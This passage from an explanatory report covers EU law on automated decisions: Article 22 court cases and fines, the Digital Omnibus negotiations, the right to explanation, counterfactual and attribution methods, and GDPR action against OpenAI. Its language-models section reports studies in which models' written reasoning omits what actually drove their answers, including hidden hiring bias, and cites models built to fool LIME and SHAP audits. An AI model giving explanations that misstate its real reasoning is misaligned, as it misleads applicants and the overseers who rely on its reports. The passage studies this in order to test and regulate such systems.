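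The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in several of the dismissals, and considered the staff's actions little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court applied Article 22 to automatic deductions from drivers' earnings and to a score estimating the probability of fraud. The drivers won access to information about the decisions. In October 2023, the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not supplying enough of it.

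The two courts in the Uber case reached opposite conclusions about whether human review had taken place. The appeal court expected Uber to prove that its review was meaningful. Drivers could hardly have proved that it wasn't, because they had no access to the company's internal records.

Authorities have imposed fines in similar cases, mostly on delivery platforms and banks.

| Authority and date | Company | Fine | Main failings |
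|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, June 2021 | Foodinho, part of the delivery group Glovo | €2.6 million | No adequate way for couriers to obtain human intervention or contest decisions |
| Italy, July 2021 | Deliveroo Italy | €2.5 million | Too little information about how the system assigned work |
| Berlin, May 2023 | A bank | €300,000 | No proper explanation of an automatic credit-card refusal |
| Italy, November 2024 | Foodinho | €5 million | Unlawful handling of couriers' data, including automatic blocking of accounts |
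| Hamburg, autumn 2025 | A financial company | €492,000 | No proper explanation of automatic credit-card refusals |

The second Foodinho case followed the death of a courier in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After he died, the platform sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account because he had failed to comply with its terms.

Neither of the two German fines establishes that banks are barred from refusing credit cards automatically. In Hamburg, the company's software had turned down several customers despite their good credit standing, but the authority fined the company for not giving them adequate reasons when they asked. Most of the cases in the table also concern missing safeguards or information, which a company can often provide while continuing to automate its decisions.

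### When human review is only a formality

A company can try to avoid Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions, by putting an employee between the software and the decision. This works only if the employee really considers each case. If the employee approves nearly everything without looking, the decision is still solely automated and the article still applies.

At a hypothetical bank, software recommends refusing certain loan applications. A reviewer checks 120 of these files in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes if she takes no breaks. She overturns two in every 1,000 recommendations, or about one every four working days.

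These figures are suspicious but not conclusive. The average of four minutes could mean she spends one minute on each of 110 simple files and 37 minutes on each of ten difficult ones. In that case, she may be reviewing the ten properly, and the question is whether one minute is enough for the others. An authority should ask for the time spent on each file, not just the average.

The low rate of overturned decisions could also mean that the software is accurate and the reviewer has little to correct, so the authority needs to know how often the software is wrong. It could ask experienced loan officers to re-examine a random sample of 200 refusals without seeing the software's recommendation. If they would have granted 16 of the loans, about 8 percent of the refusals were wrong, or 80 in every 1,000. The reviewer overturned two in 1,000. Even allowing for chance in a sample of this size, the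 true figure is unlikely to be below about 50 in 1,000, so she is missing nearly all of the mistakes.

Some other checks are cheaper:

- **Test files.** The bank adds files with a known error, such as an income with a missing zero, and counts how many the reviewer catches.
- **Access.** System logs show whether she opened the applicant's documents or saw only the score.
- **Authority.** Internal rules show whether she can approve a loan herself, and whether disagreeing with the software means extra paperwork or a missed target.

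The GDPR does not set a minimum reading time for reviewers or a required rate of overturned decisions. A fixed rate would be easy to manipulate, because a bank that had to overturn 5 percent of its refusals could pick them at random.

Research gives some reason to doubt that human reviewers will reliably correct software's mistakes, especially when they see its answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but were still right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when the suggestion was right.

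Until 2019, Poland's public job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This figure is ambiguous in the same way as the invented bank's, because nobody measured how many of the categories were wrong.

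Other studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

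*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants did not follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people do not trust algorithms more than human experts, but it does not show that they are good at noticing bad advice from either.

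The Allegheny staff had information that did not come from the scan or the software, which the radiologists largely lacked. A reviewer who has only the score and a summary generated from the same data has nothing independent to check the score against. An overseer who wants human review to work should therefore probably care more about whether reviewers have such information than about whether a human signs the decision.

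### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the data omnibus, which most sources call the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft of 20 February, reproduces the proposed wording. The Commission's proposal would have allowed automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applied, so other automated decisions would have remained unlawful. But it no longer described a right, and it extended the contract exception to decisions that a human could also make.

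The Commission wanted to give companies more legal certainty. Under its proposal, a bank that automatically rejects a request for a small overdraft would not have to show that a person could not have made the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the bank would have to choose the least intrusive. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would have stayed, because they are in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which the proposal left unchanged.

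European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, objected that companies could then justify automated decisions more easily whenever a contract was involved. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* recommended that the Council not reopen the article.

The Commission's concern about the wording was reasonable, because under a literal reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. But the 2018 guidelines had already dealt with this through a test of whether human involvement was practical. The proposal would have removed much of that test and left applicants more dependent on a review after the decision. Such a review protects only people who request it, and only if the reviewer does more than confirm the refusal.

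The February draft deleted the change. By March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed signs that some of the proposals it considered most dangerous were losing support, but the network still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

Part of the change returned in April. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the presidency of the Council of the EU (the member state that chairs its meetings), describes a new version of Article 22 that keeps both the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the current text. However, the accompanying recital repeats the Commission's view that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. A recital cannot override the article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". Companies would therefore get some of what the Commission had offered, but with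 less certainty.

Some governments thought the Council had removed too much from the package as a whole. In the Council of the EU's June *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark accepted each change individually but complained that together they left little simplification. An agreement planned for the end of June then fell through. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech technology association AAVIT, Germany and seven other countries had asked for more time.

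The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They had failed to adopt a compromise two weeks earlier, and the text they accepted gave trade secrets stronger protection, one of Germany's main demands, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

The mandate's effect on automated decisions is less clear. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the main GDPR changes, including ones on sensitive data and AI training, but does not mention Article 22. This is weak evidence that the member states abandoned the April wording, because a news summary could easily leave out a change made mainly through a recital.

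The mandate is only the Council's opening position. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains that Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has a position too. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report, which largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

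That draft report is not yet Parliament's position. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Rijo notes that noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, as weakening privacy. In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within that group. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the existing Article 22 still applies, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

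## Getting an explanation of an automated decision

A person who wants to contest an automated decision needs to know how the controller reached it. The GDPR requires controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years about whether this means an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

### What Articles 13 to 15 promise

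The phrase appears in three articles. Article 13(2)(f) requires a controller to give the information when it collects data from the person. Article 14(2)(g) applies when the data come from another source, such as a credit agency, and usually allows the controller up to a month. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for the information, including after a refusal. All three articles also require the controller to explain the significance of the processing and its "envisaged consequences" for the person.

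The duty applies to automated decisions covered by Article 22. The phrase "at least in those cases" makes it unclear whether a controller must ever explain other kinds of profiling.

None of the three articles uses the word "explanation". It appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding but lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

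Goodman and Flaxman started the argument in 2016, two years before the GDPR began to apply, with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They told machine-learning researchers that people would soon be able to demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought the explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for instance whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Their legal analysis was brief, and it treated "the logic involved" as the reasons for a particular decision without showing that the two were the same.

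Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed that step in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it produced a particular result, and argued that the GDPR guarantees only the first. The European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the negotiators left it in the recital. Article 13 also requires the controller to provide the information before it has made any decision, when it can only describe the system in general. They reasoned that Article 15 should mean the same thing because it uses the same words.

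The drafting history is good evidence that the legislators did not include a right to an explanation in Article 22. It is weaker evidence about Article 15, which they drafted separately. The identical wording in Articles 13 to 15 is also weaker evidence than it seems that Article 15 requires only a general answer. A person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when the controller has more to disclose, so the same phrase can require a general answer before a decision and a specific one after it.

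Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to an explanation, whatever one calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must at least let that person use their rights. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining an individual result. If a system always treats the same inputs in the same way, a full description of it, together with the person's data, also explains the result. This works for a short scoring formula but helps much less with a large neural network, because nobody could follow the full description.

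In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale asked instead whether the right to an explanation would be worth much. Most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to use explanations, and someone who sees only their own case cannot tell that a system disadvantages a whole group. Edwards and Veale preferred the GDPR's other tools, such as impact assessments and certification.

Their objection does not affect whether the right exists. They also undervalue explanations in simple cases, such as when an applicant has a false entry on her record. An explanation helps her more than an impact assessment she will never see. But nobody in the dispute had a good answer to their point about discrimination against groups.

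### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled much of this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

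In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken Article 15. The agency then gave her nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK challenged the council in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included:

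- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value the formula assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The court relied mainly on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot properly use their right to contest a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. It also used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, although Wachter and colleagues had thought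 the recital could not be applied to that article.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how.

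The court required the agency to explain the difference between the score it had shown CK and the profile that led to the refusal. It did not adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to test the agency's explanation against other people's scores.

A controller can no longer withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. If the controller considers part of the information secret, or if disclosing it would reveal other people's data, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The change also matters in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2014 that SCHUFA could keep its scoring method secret.

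The judgment is closest to Selbst and Powles's view. Wachter and colleagues were wrong about the right to an individual explanation, but they correctly argued that the right is narrow because it applies only when there is an automated decision. Most of the later litigation has been about that condition.

### National courts since the judgment

Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the credit agencies' trade association. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which an Austrian court ordered an agency to explain the procedure and principles behind a score. In September 2025, datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports, the authority prohibited another agency, KSV1870, from scoring a complainant for automated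 decisions without consent. The authority also found that KSV1870 had failed to inform the complainant under Articles 14 and 15.

In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, issued an unusually precise disclosure order. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused every time. The court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the scores it had sent to the banks, the data behind them and, for each item of data, the score she would have had without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to group them and show their combined effect. Otherwise, if removing any one of a person's five recent credit enquiries left her score unchanged, SCHUFA could report that none of them mattered, even if together they lowered her score.

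SCHUFA claimed trade secrecy, but LG Bayreuth thought the figures would not let a competitor rebuild its system. The formula itself might have helped a competitor, but it would have been no use to the woman. The court also awarded her €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness, although it accepted that the banks might well have refused her anyway.

Other German courts stopped earlier because the applicants could not show that a score had determined any decision. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg found it insufficient that a score might have influenced a decision. The court in Bamberg took the same approach in a provisional notice, OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). The claimant suspected that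 a poor score was why they did not get a flat. The judges replied that landlords choose tenants for many reasons, including a higher offer from someone else, and that the credit agency did not have to prove anything about other people's decisions.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), reached a similar result in June. A mail-order company had checked a man's credit in 2019, and he asked the credit agency for an explanation in 2021. The lower court ruled for him because a poor score could lead the company to refuse payment by instalments automatically. The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that it might have contributed to a decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that it was not. It overturned the ruling because nobody had established that the company had made an actual decision about the man, which left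 him without an explanation five years after his request.

Under these rulings, applicants must show that the score was decisive to get an explanation, but they may need the explanation to find out whether it was. LG Bayreuth had dealt with this problem by presuming that banks relied on SCHUFA's scores, because they pay for them, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise. That presumption is reasonable for small online loans, which banks process in bulk, but much less reasonable for a private landlord with twenty applicants.

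Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the issue on 21 October 2026 and set aside the judgments in four cases about SCHUFA scores, which the court in Dresden must hear again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA still owes an explanation only if the score was decisive, according to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), whose headline calls the ruling a victory for the data collectors. That seems premature, because *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the court strengthened consumers' position on evidence, even though SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now. If so, the strict Bamberg approach to proof may not last.

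An applicant can avoid some of the difficulty by asking the lender first. The lender knows whether it used a score and must disclose the personal data it holds, including their source. Borrowers also have a broader right outside the GDPR. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, they can ask for an explanation whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a human was involved too. (The AI Act has its own right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.)

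### A worked example

Suppose a lender uses this formula:

Score = 600 + 0.05 × monthly income in euros − 40 × missed payments + 2 × months at current address

Its software approves applicants who score 650 or more and refuses the rest, with no human involved. One applicant earns €1,800 a month, has two missed payments on her record and has lived at her address for 15 months. Her score is 600 + 90 − 80 + 30 = 640, so the software refuses the loan. She asks the lender for the logic involved, and this answer would fail:

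> Our automated system assessed your application using financial and personal data, including your income, payment history and address. It weighted these factors appropriately. Unfortunately, you did not reach the score we require. The details of the calculation are a trade secret.

The lender's letter lists the kinds of data it used but not their values, so the applicant cannot tell which data counted against her or that she was only ten points short of approval. If the lender believes its formula is a trade secret, it has to show the formula to the authority or a court instead of refusing to disclose it.

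Sending her the formula alone would probably fail too. This one is short enough for some applicants to work out, but she would still not know which figures the lender had entered or what score she needed. The following answer should pass:

> We refused your application because your score was 640 and we require 650. Our software made the decision without human involvement. Every applicant starts with 600 points, and we then used three facts about you. Your monthly income of €1,800 added 90 points (5 for every €100), your two missed payments took away 80 (40 for each), and your 15 months at your current address added 30 (2 for each month). We obtained the information about missed payments from a credit agency, whose address is below. You would have reached 650 with a monthly income of €2,000, or after 20 months at your address. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored 680.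 If any of this is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, please reply to this letter. A member of staff who can change the decision will consider what you tell us.

If she paid one of those two bills on time, she now knows that an error in the record led to the refusal and where the error came from. If the record is right, she can see that she would qualify for the loan in five months, provided nothing else changes and the lender keeps the same formula and threshold.

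The letter explains the rule but does not justify it. Under this formula, one missed payment lowers the score by the same amount as having €800 less in monthly income, and the applicant does not learn whether that reflects the real risk of default. She also cannot tell whether the points for time at an address disadvantage recent immigrants. Edwards and Veale raised this problem, and investigating it would require data on many applicants.

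The order in the Bayreuth case would also require the lender to provide the score without each item. Even in this simple formula, "without" has more than one meaning. The lender could set the missing value to zero or replace it with the average for applicants, which in this example is €2,400 for income, 0.5 for missed payments and 40 months for time at the same address.

| Item left out | Her score with zero instead | Her score with the average instead |
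|---|---|---|
| Income of €1,800 | 550 | 670 |
| Two missed payments | 720 | 700 |
| 15 months at address | 610 | 690 |

Her actual score was 640, so her income appears to have helped her in the first column and hurt her in the second. Both are correct, because she earns more than nothing and less than average. A lender could choose whichever comparison looked better, so it should have to state which one it used. The sentence about an income of €2,000 avoids this problem because it includes the alternative.

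### Neural networks

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that uses 300 facts about each applicant. The network calculates the score using a very large number of parameters, none of which has a simple meaning like "40 points for each missed payment". The lender can still list the data it used, but it can no longer read the points for each fact from a formula.

It can still say what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of answer in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), so two of the scholars who had denied the right also helped develop a practical way to meet it. The lender searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

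λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the score the model gives the altered application x′, y is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how much the two applications differ. The first term pushes the search towards the required score, and the second keeps the changes small. The lender increases λ until the altered application scores close enough to y. The lender only has to run the model to do this, so the method works however complicated the model is.

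Which change the letter mentions depends on how d compares different kinds of change. In the worked example, €200 more income and five more months at an address both raise the score by ten points, but it is not obvious which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies among applicants. If the typical variation were €800 for income and 30 months for the address, the changes would count as 0.25 and about 0.17, so the letter would mention the address.

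Neural networks add a further difficulty because their scores need not rise steadily with income. A network could approve this applicant at an income of €2,000 and refuse her at €2,100. A letter that mentioned only the first figure would be accurate but would mislead her about how the system works. The lender should therefore test a range of values around each alternative it reports. Some alternatives are useless as advice, since nobody can become younger or undo a payment they really missed. They may still reveal an error or an unlawful criterion.

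Another approach is to estimate how much each fact contributed to the result. LIME, a method from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's scores for them and fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model for similar applicants. SHAP, from 2017, divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the facts. It adds the facts in different orders and averages the change each one makes. Both methods give a short list that a customer could read, but the list describes an approximation made after the decision.

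Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular explanation methods often give different answers about which facts mattered most for the same prediction. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this, and they had no agreed way of choosing between the answers. This happens partly because the methods compare an applicant with different alternatives, the problem shown in the table above.

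A company can also deceive these tools deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race or gender in real cases, including one based on data about German loan applicants. The artificial copies that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real applications, so the models could detect them and switch to a harmless rule, which the tools then reported. An authority that suspects discrimination should therefore not rely on an attribution the company produced itself.

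The judgment requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether an approximation is good enough. A tested counterfactual is probably a safer answer than an attribution, which is harder to test. The counterfactual is a specific claim about the model's behaviour, and an authority can check it by entering the altered application.

The lender may not need a neural network. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that with well-organised data such as credit records, models that people can read are often about as accurate as those they cannot. Where that is true, the lender could have avoided the problem by using a readable model, and the court's statement that complexity is no excuse seems fair. The court's position is harder on companies whose systems must interpret free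 text or images, because readable models usually perform much worse at those tasks.

### Language models

A lender could also give the application, the bank statements and the applicant's covering letter to a language model and ask it to approve or refuse the loan and give reasons. The reasons would probably look much like the letter that passes. But the model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the refusal.

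Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

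Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did somewhat better but not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

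Both experiments infer the real cause from changes in the answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two results. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

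Karvonen and Marks came closest to testing a decision that Article 22 would cover. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), they asked models to select job candidates and varied details that suggested race or gender. When they added realistic information about the employer, the rates at which models recommended an interview differed by up to 12 percent between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this. An applicant who received that reasoning as an explanation could not have discovered the bias from it.

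Newer models' explanations of their decisions may be more accurate, so these percentages do not establish how a system in use today would perform. But they show that a company has to test its own model before presenting the model's explanation as the procedure actually applied. Without that test, the company's letter could be clear but wrong, which would not satisfy Article 15.

The company can run that test much as the researchers did, by changing one fact, such as the income or the name, and keeping everything else the same. A language model may answer differently each time, so the company has to run both versions repeatedly. If the model refuses 90 of 100 copies of the original application and only 20 of 100 copies with a higher income, income clearly matters, even if the written reasons don't mention it. If changing the applicant's name has a similar effect, the lender may be discriminating,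 which is more serious than sending an unclear letter. An applicant cannot run this test herself, because she has only one refusal and no access to the model, but a data protection authority can demand the information it needs to run one.

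## Acting against a model trained on personal data

Almost every company that builds a general-purpose AI model collects and analyses text about millions of people. The GDPR doesn't mention these models, but it covers the personal data that go into them or come out of them. A data protection authority can therefore use its ordinary powers on a model, from demanding information to banning the processing.

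### Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used these powers on ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante learned of this from the press. Ten days after the bug, it first ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, according to its final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy.

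The Garante also sent OpenAI two rounds of questions. OpenAI answered that more than 99 percent of the data for pre-training, the first stage of training, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The company said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed that information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. The Garante published these answers in its decision but removed some passages, including part of what OpenAI had said about filtering.

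Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and its measures against them. It does not have to publish the assessment, but an authority can demand it. OpenAI's earliest draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release and too late to influence the version the public first used.

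Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. A company that scrapes the web cannot realistically ask everyone whose data it collects for consent, and it has no contract with them, so developers usually rely on their "legitimate interests". The Garante found no evidence that OpenAI had chosen any legal basis before it began training. The document in which OpenAI weighed its interests against other people's was undated, and the company produced it only on request.

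OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before ChatGPT's release, because it had no office in the EU and offered nothing to people there. Any company that trains a model abroad before selling it in Europe could make the same argument. The court that later heard the case did not rule on this argument.

On 11 April 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. Among other things, OpenAI had to:

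- publish a notice about training, addressed to users and to other people whose data it had collected
- let both groups object to the use of their data for training
- let people have false statements about them corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible
- base training on consent or legitimate interests, not on its contract with users
- check users' ages.

OpenAI published the notice, chose legitimate interests as its legal basis, added an objection form and asked new users for their date of birth. The Garante let ChatGPT return, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported. OpenAI said only that it was still researching how to correct inaccurate personal data. None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete the model.

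### When a model contains personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data, because they store fragments of words and statistical links between them, not records about people. On this view, a person can ask a company to correct a chatbot's answer but has no GDPR rights over the model itself.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common interpretations, took a different position in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the Irish authority's request, guides the authorities but does not bind the courts.

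According to the EDPB, the authority must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain them through a query, intentionally or not. The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. It may therefore expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one that only the company's own staff can use.

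The company has to support its claim with evidence. Authorities should look at how it chose and filtered its sources, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any single record. They should also look at how well the model resisted known attacks. In one of these, membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the company tried. If the company's documents do not support its claim, authorities can treat that as a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

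The test will probably be hard for a large language model trained on the open web to pass, because it applies to each of the millions of people in the data, and a few successful extractions would be enough for the model to fail.

### The legitimate-interest test

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a test with three steps:

1. **Interest.** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
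2. **Necessity.** The processing must serve that interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. If the company could do as well without personal data, it fails.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Most disputes are about the balance, which depends on how sensitive the data are, how much the company collects, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Someone who publishes a professional profile might expect a company to copy it, but someone who wrote about depression on a small forum in 2009 would hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the post, even though anyone could read it.

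A company can improve its position by masking names, leaving out websites that are intrusive or whose operators refuse scraping, or giving people time to object between collection and training. The EDPB counts such measures as mitigation only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. It lists many factors but does not say how much weight to give each one, so two authorities could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

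### The consequences of unlawful training

If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order the company to erase the data concerned. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would solve the problem instead.

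Whether anyone may keep using the model depends on whether it still contains personal data. If it does and the developer runs it, the authority counts the unlawful training against the developer when assessing the later use. If another company runs it, that company should have checked where the model came from, and it cannot ignore an authority's finding that the developer broke the law. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use.

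The rule on anonymous models gives developers a reason to remove personal data. It could also let a company keep most of the benefit of unlawful training, because the company may go on selling the model after paying a fine. An authority can still impose measures for the training, but an order to delete the model would be harder to justify once it no longer contains personal data.

### The fine on OpenAI and the appeal

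In December 2024, the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had failed to identify a legal basis for training, inform people properly, check users' ages, report the data breach to the regulator, or run the information campaign the regulator had ordered. OpenAI also had to fund a six-month public campaign in the Italian media. The company called the decision "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

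The Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante issued its decision nine months later.

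The Garante had anticipated this problem. It sent the charge about inaccurate answers to Ireland because that breach was ongoing, and kept the charges about conduct it considered finished. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and held that a pending case must move to the lead authority unless a final decision already exists. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish authority will presumably take up the charges.

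Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) disputes that Ireland can do so. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it released ChatGPT. If they are right, a company could escape punishment for earlier conduct by opening an office shortly before an authority fines it. However, the EDPB's 2019 opinion, on which the court relied, provides that a transferred case continues before the new authority, which implies that the new authority can decide it. That opinion is not binding either, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

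Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI. The temporary ban, by contrast, led OpenAI to change its service within weeks.

### Replika, DeepSeek and Meta

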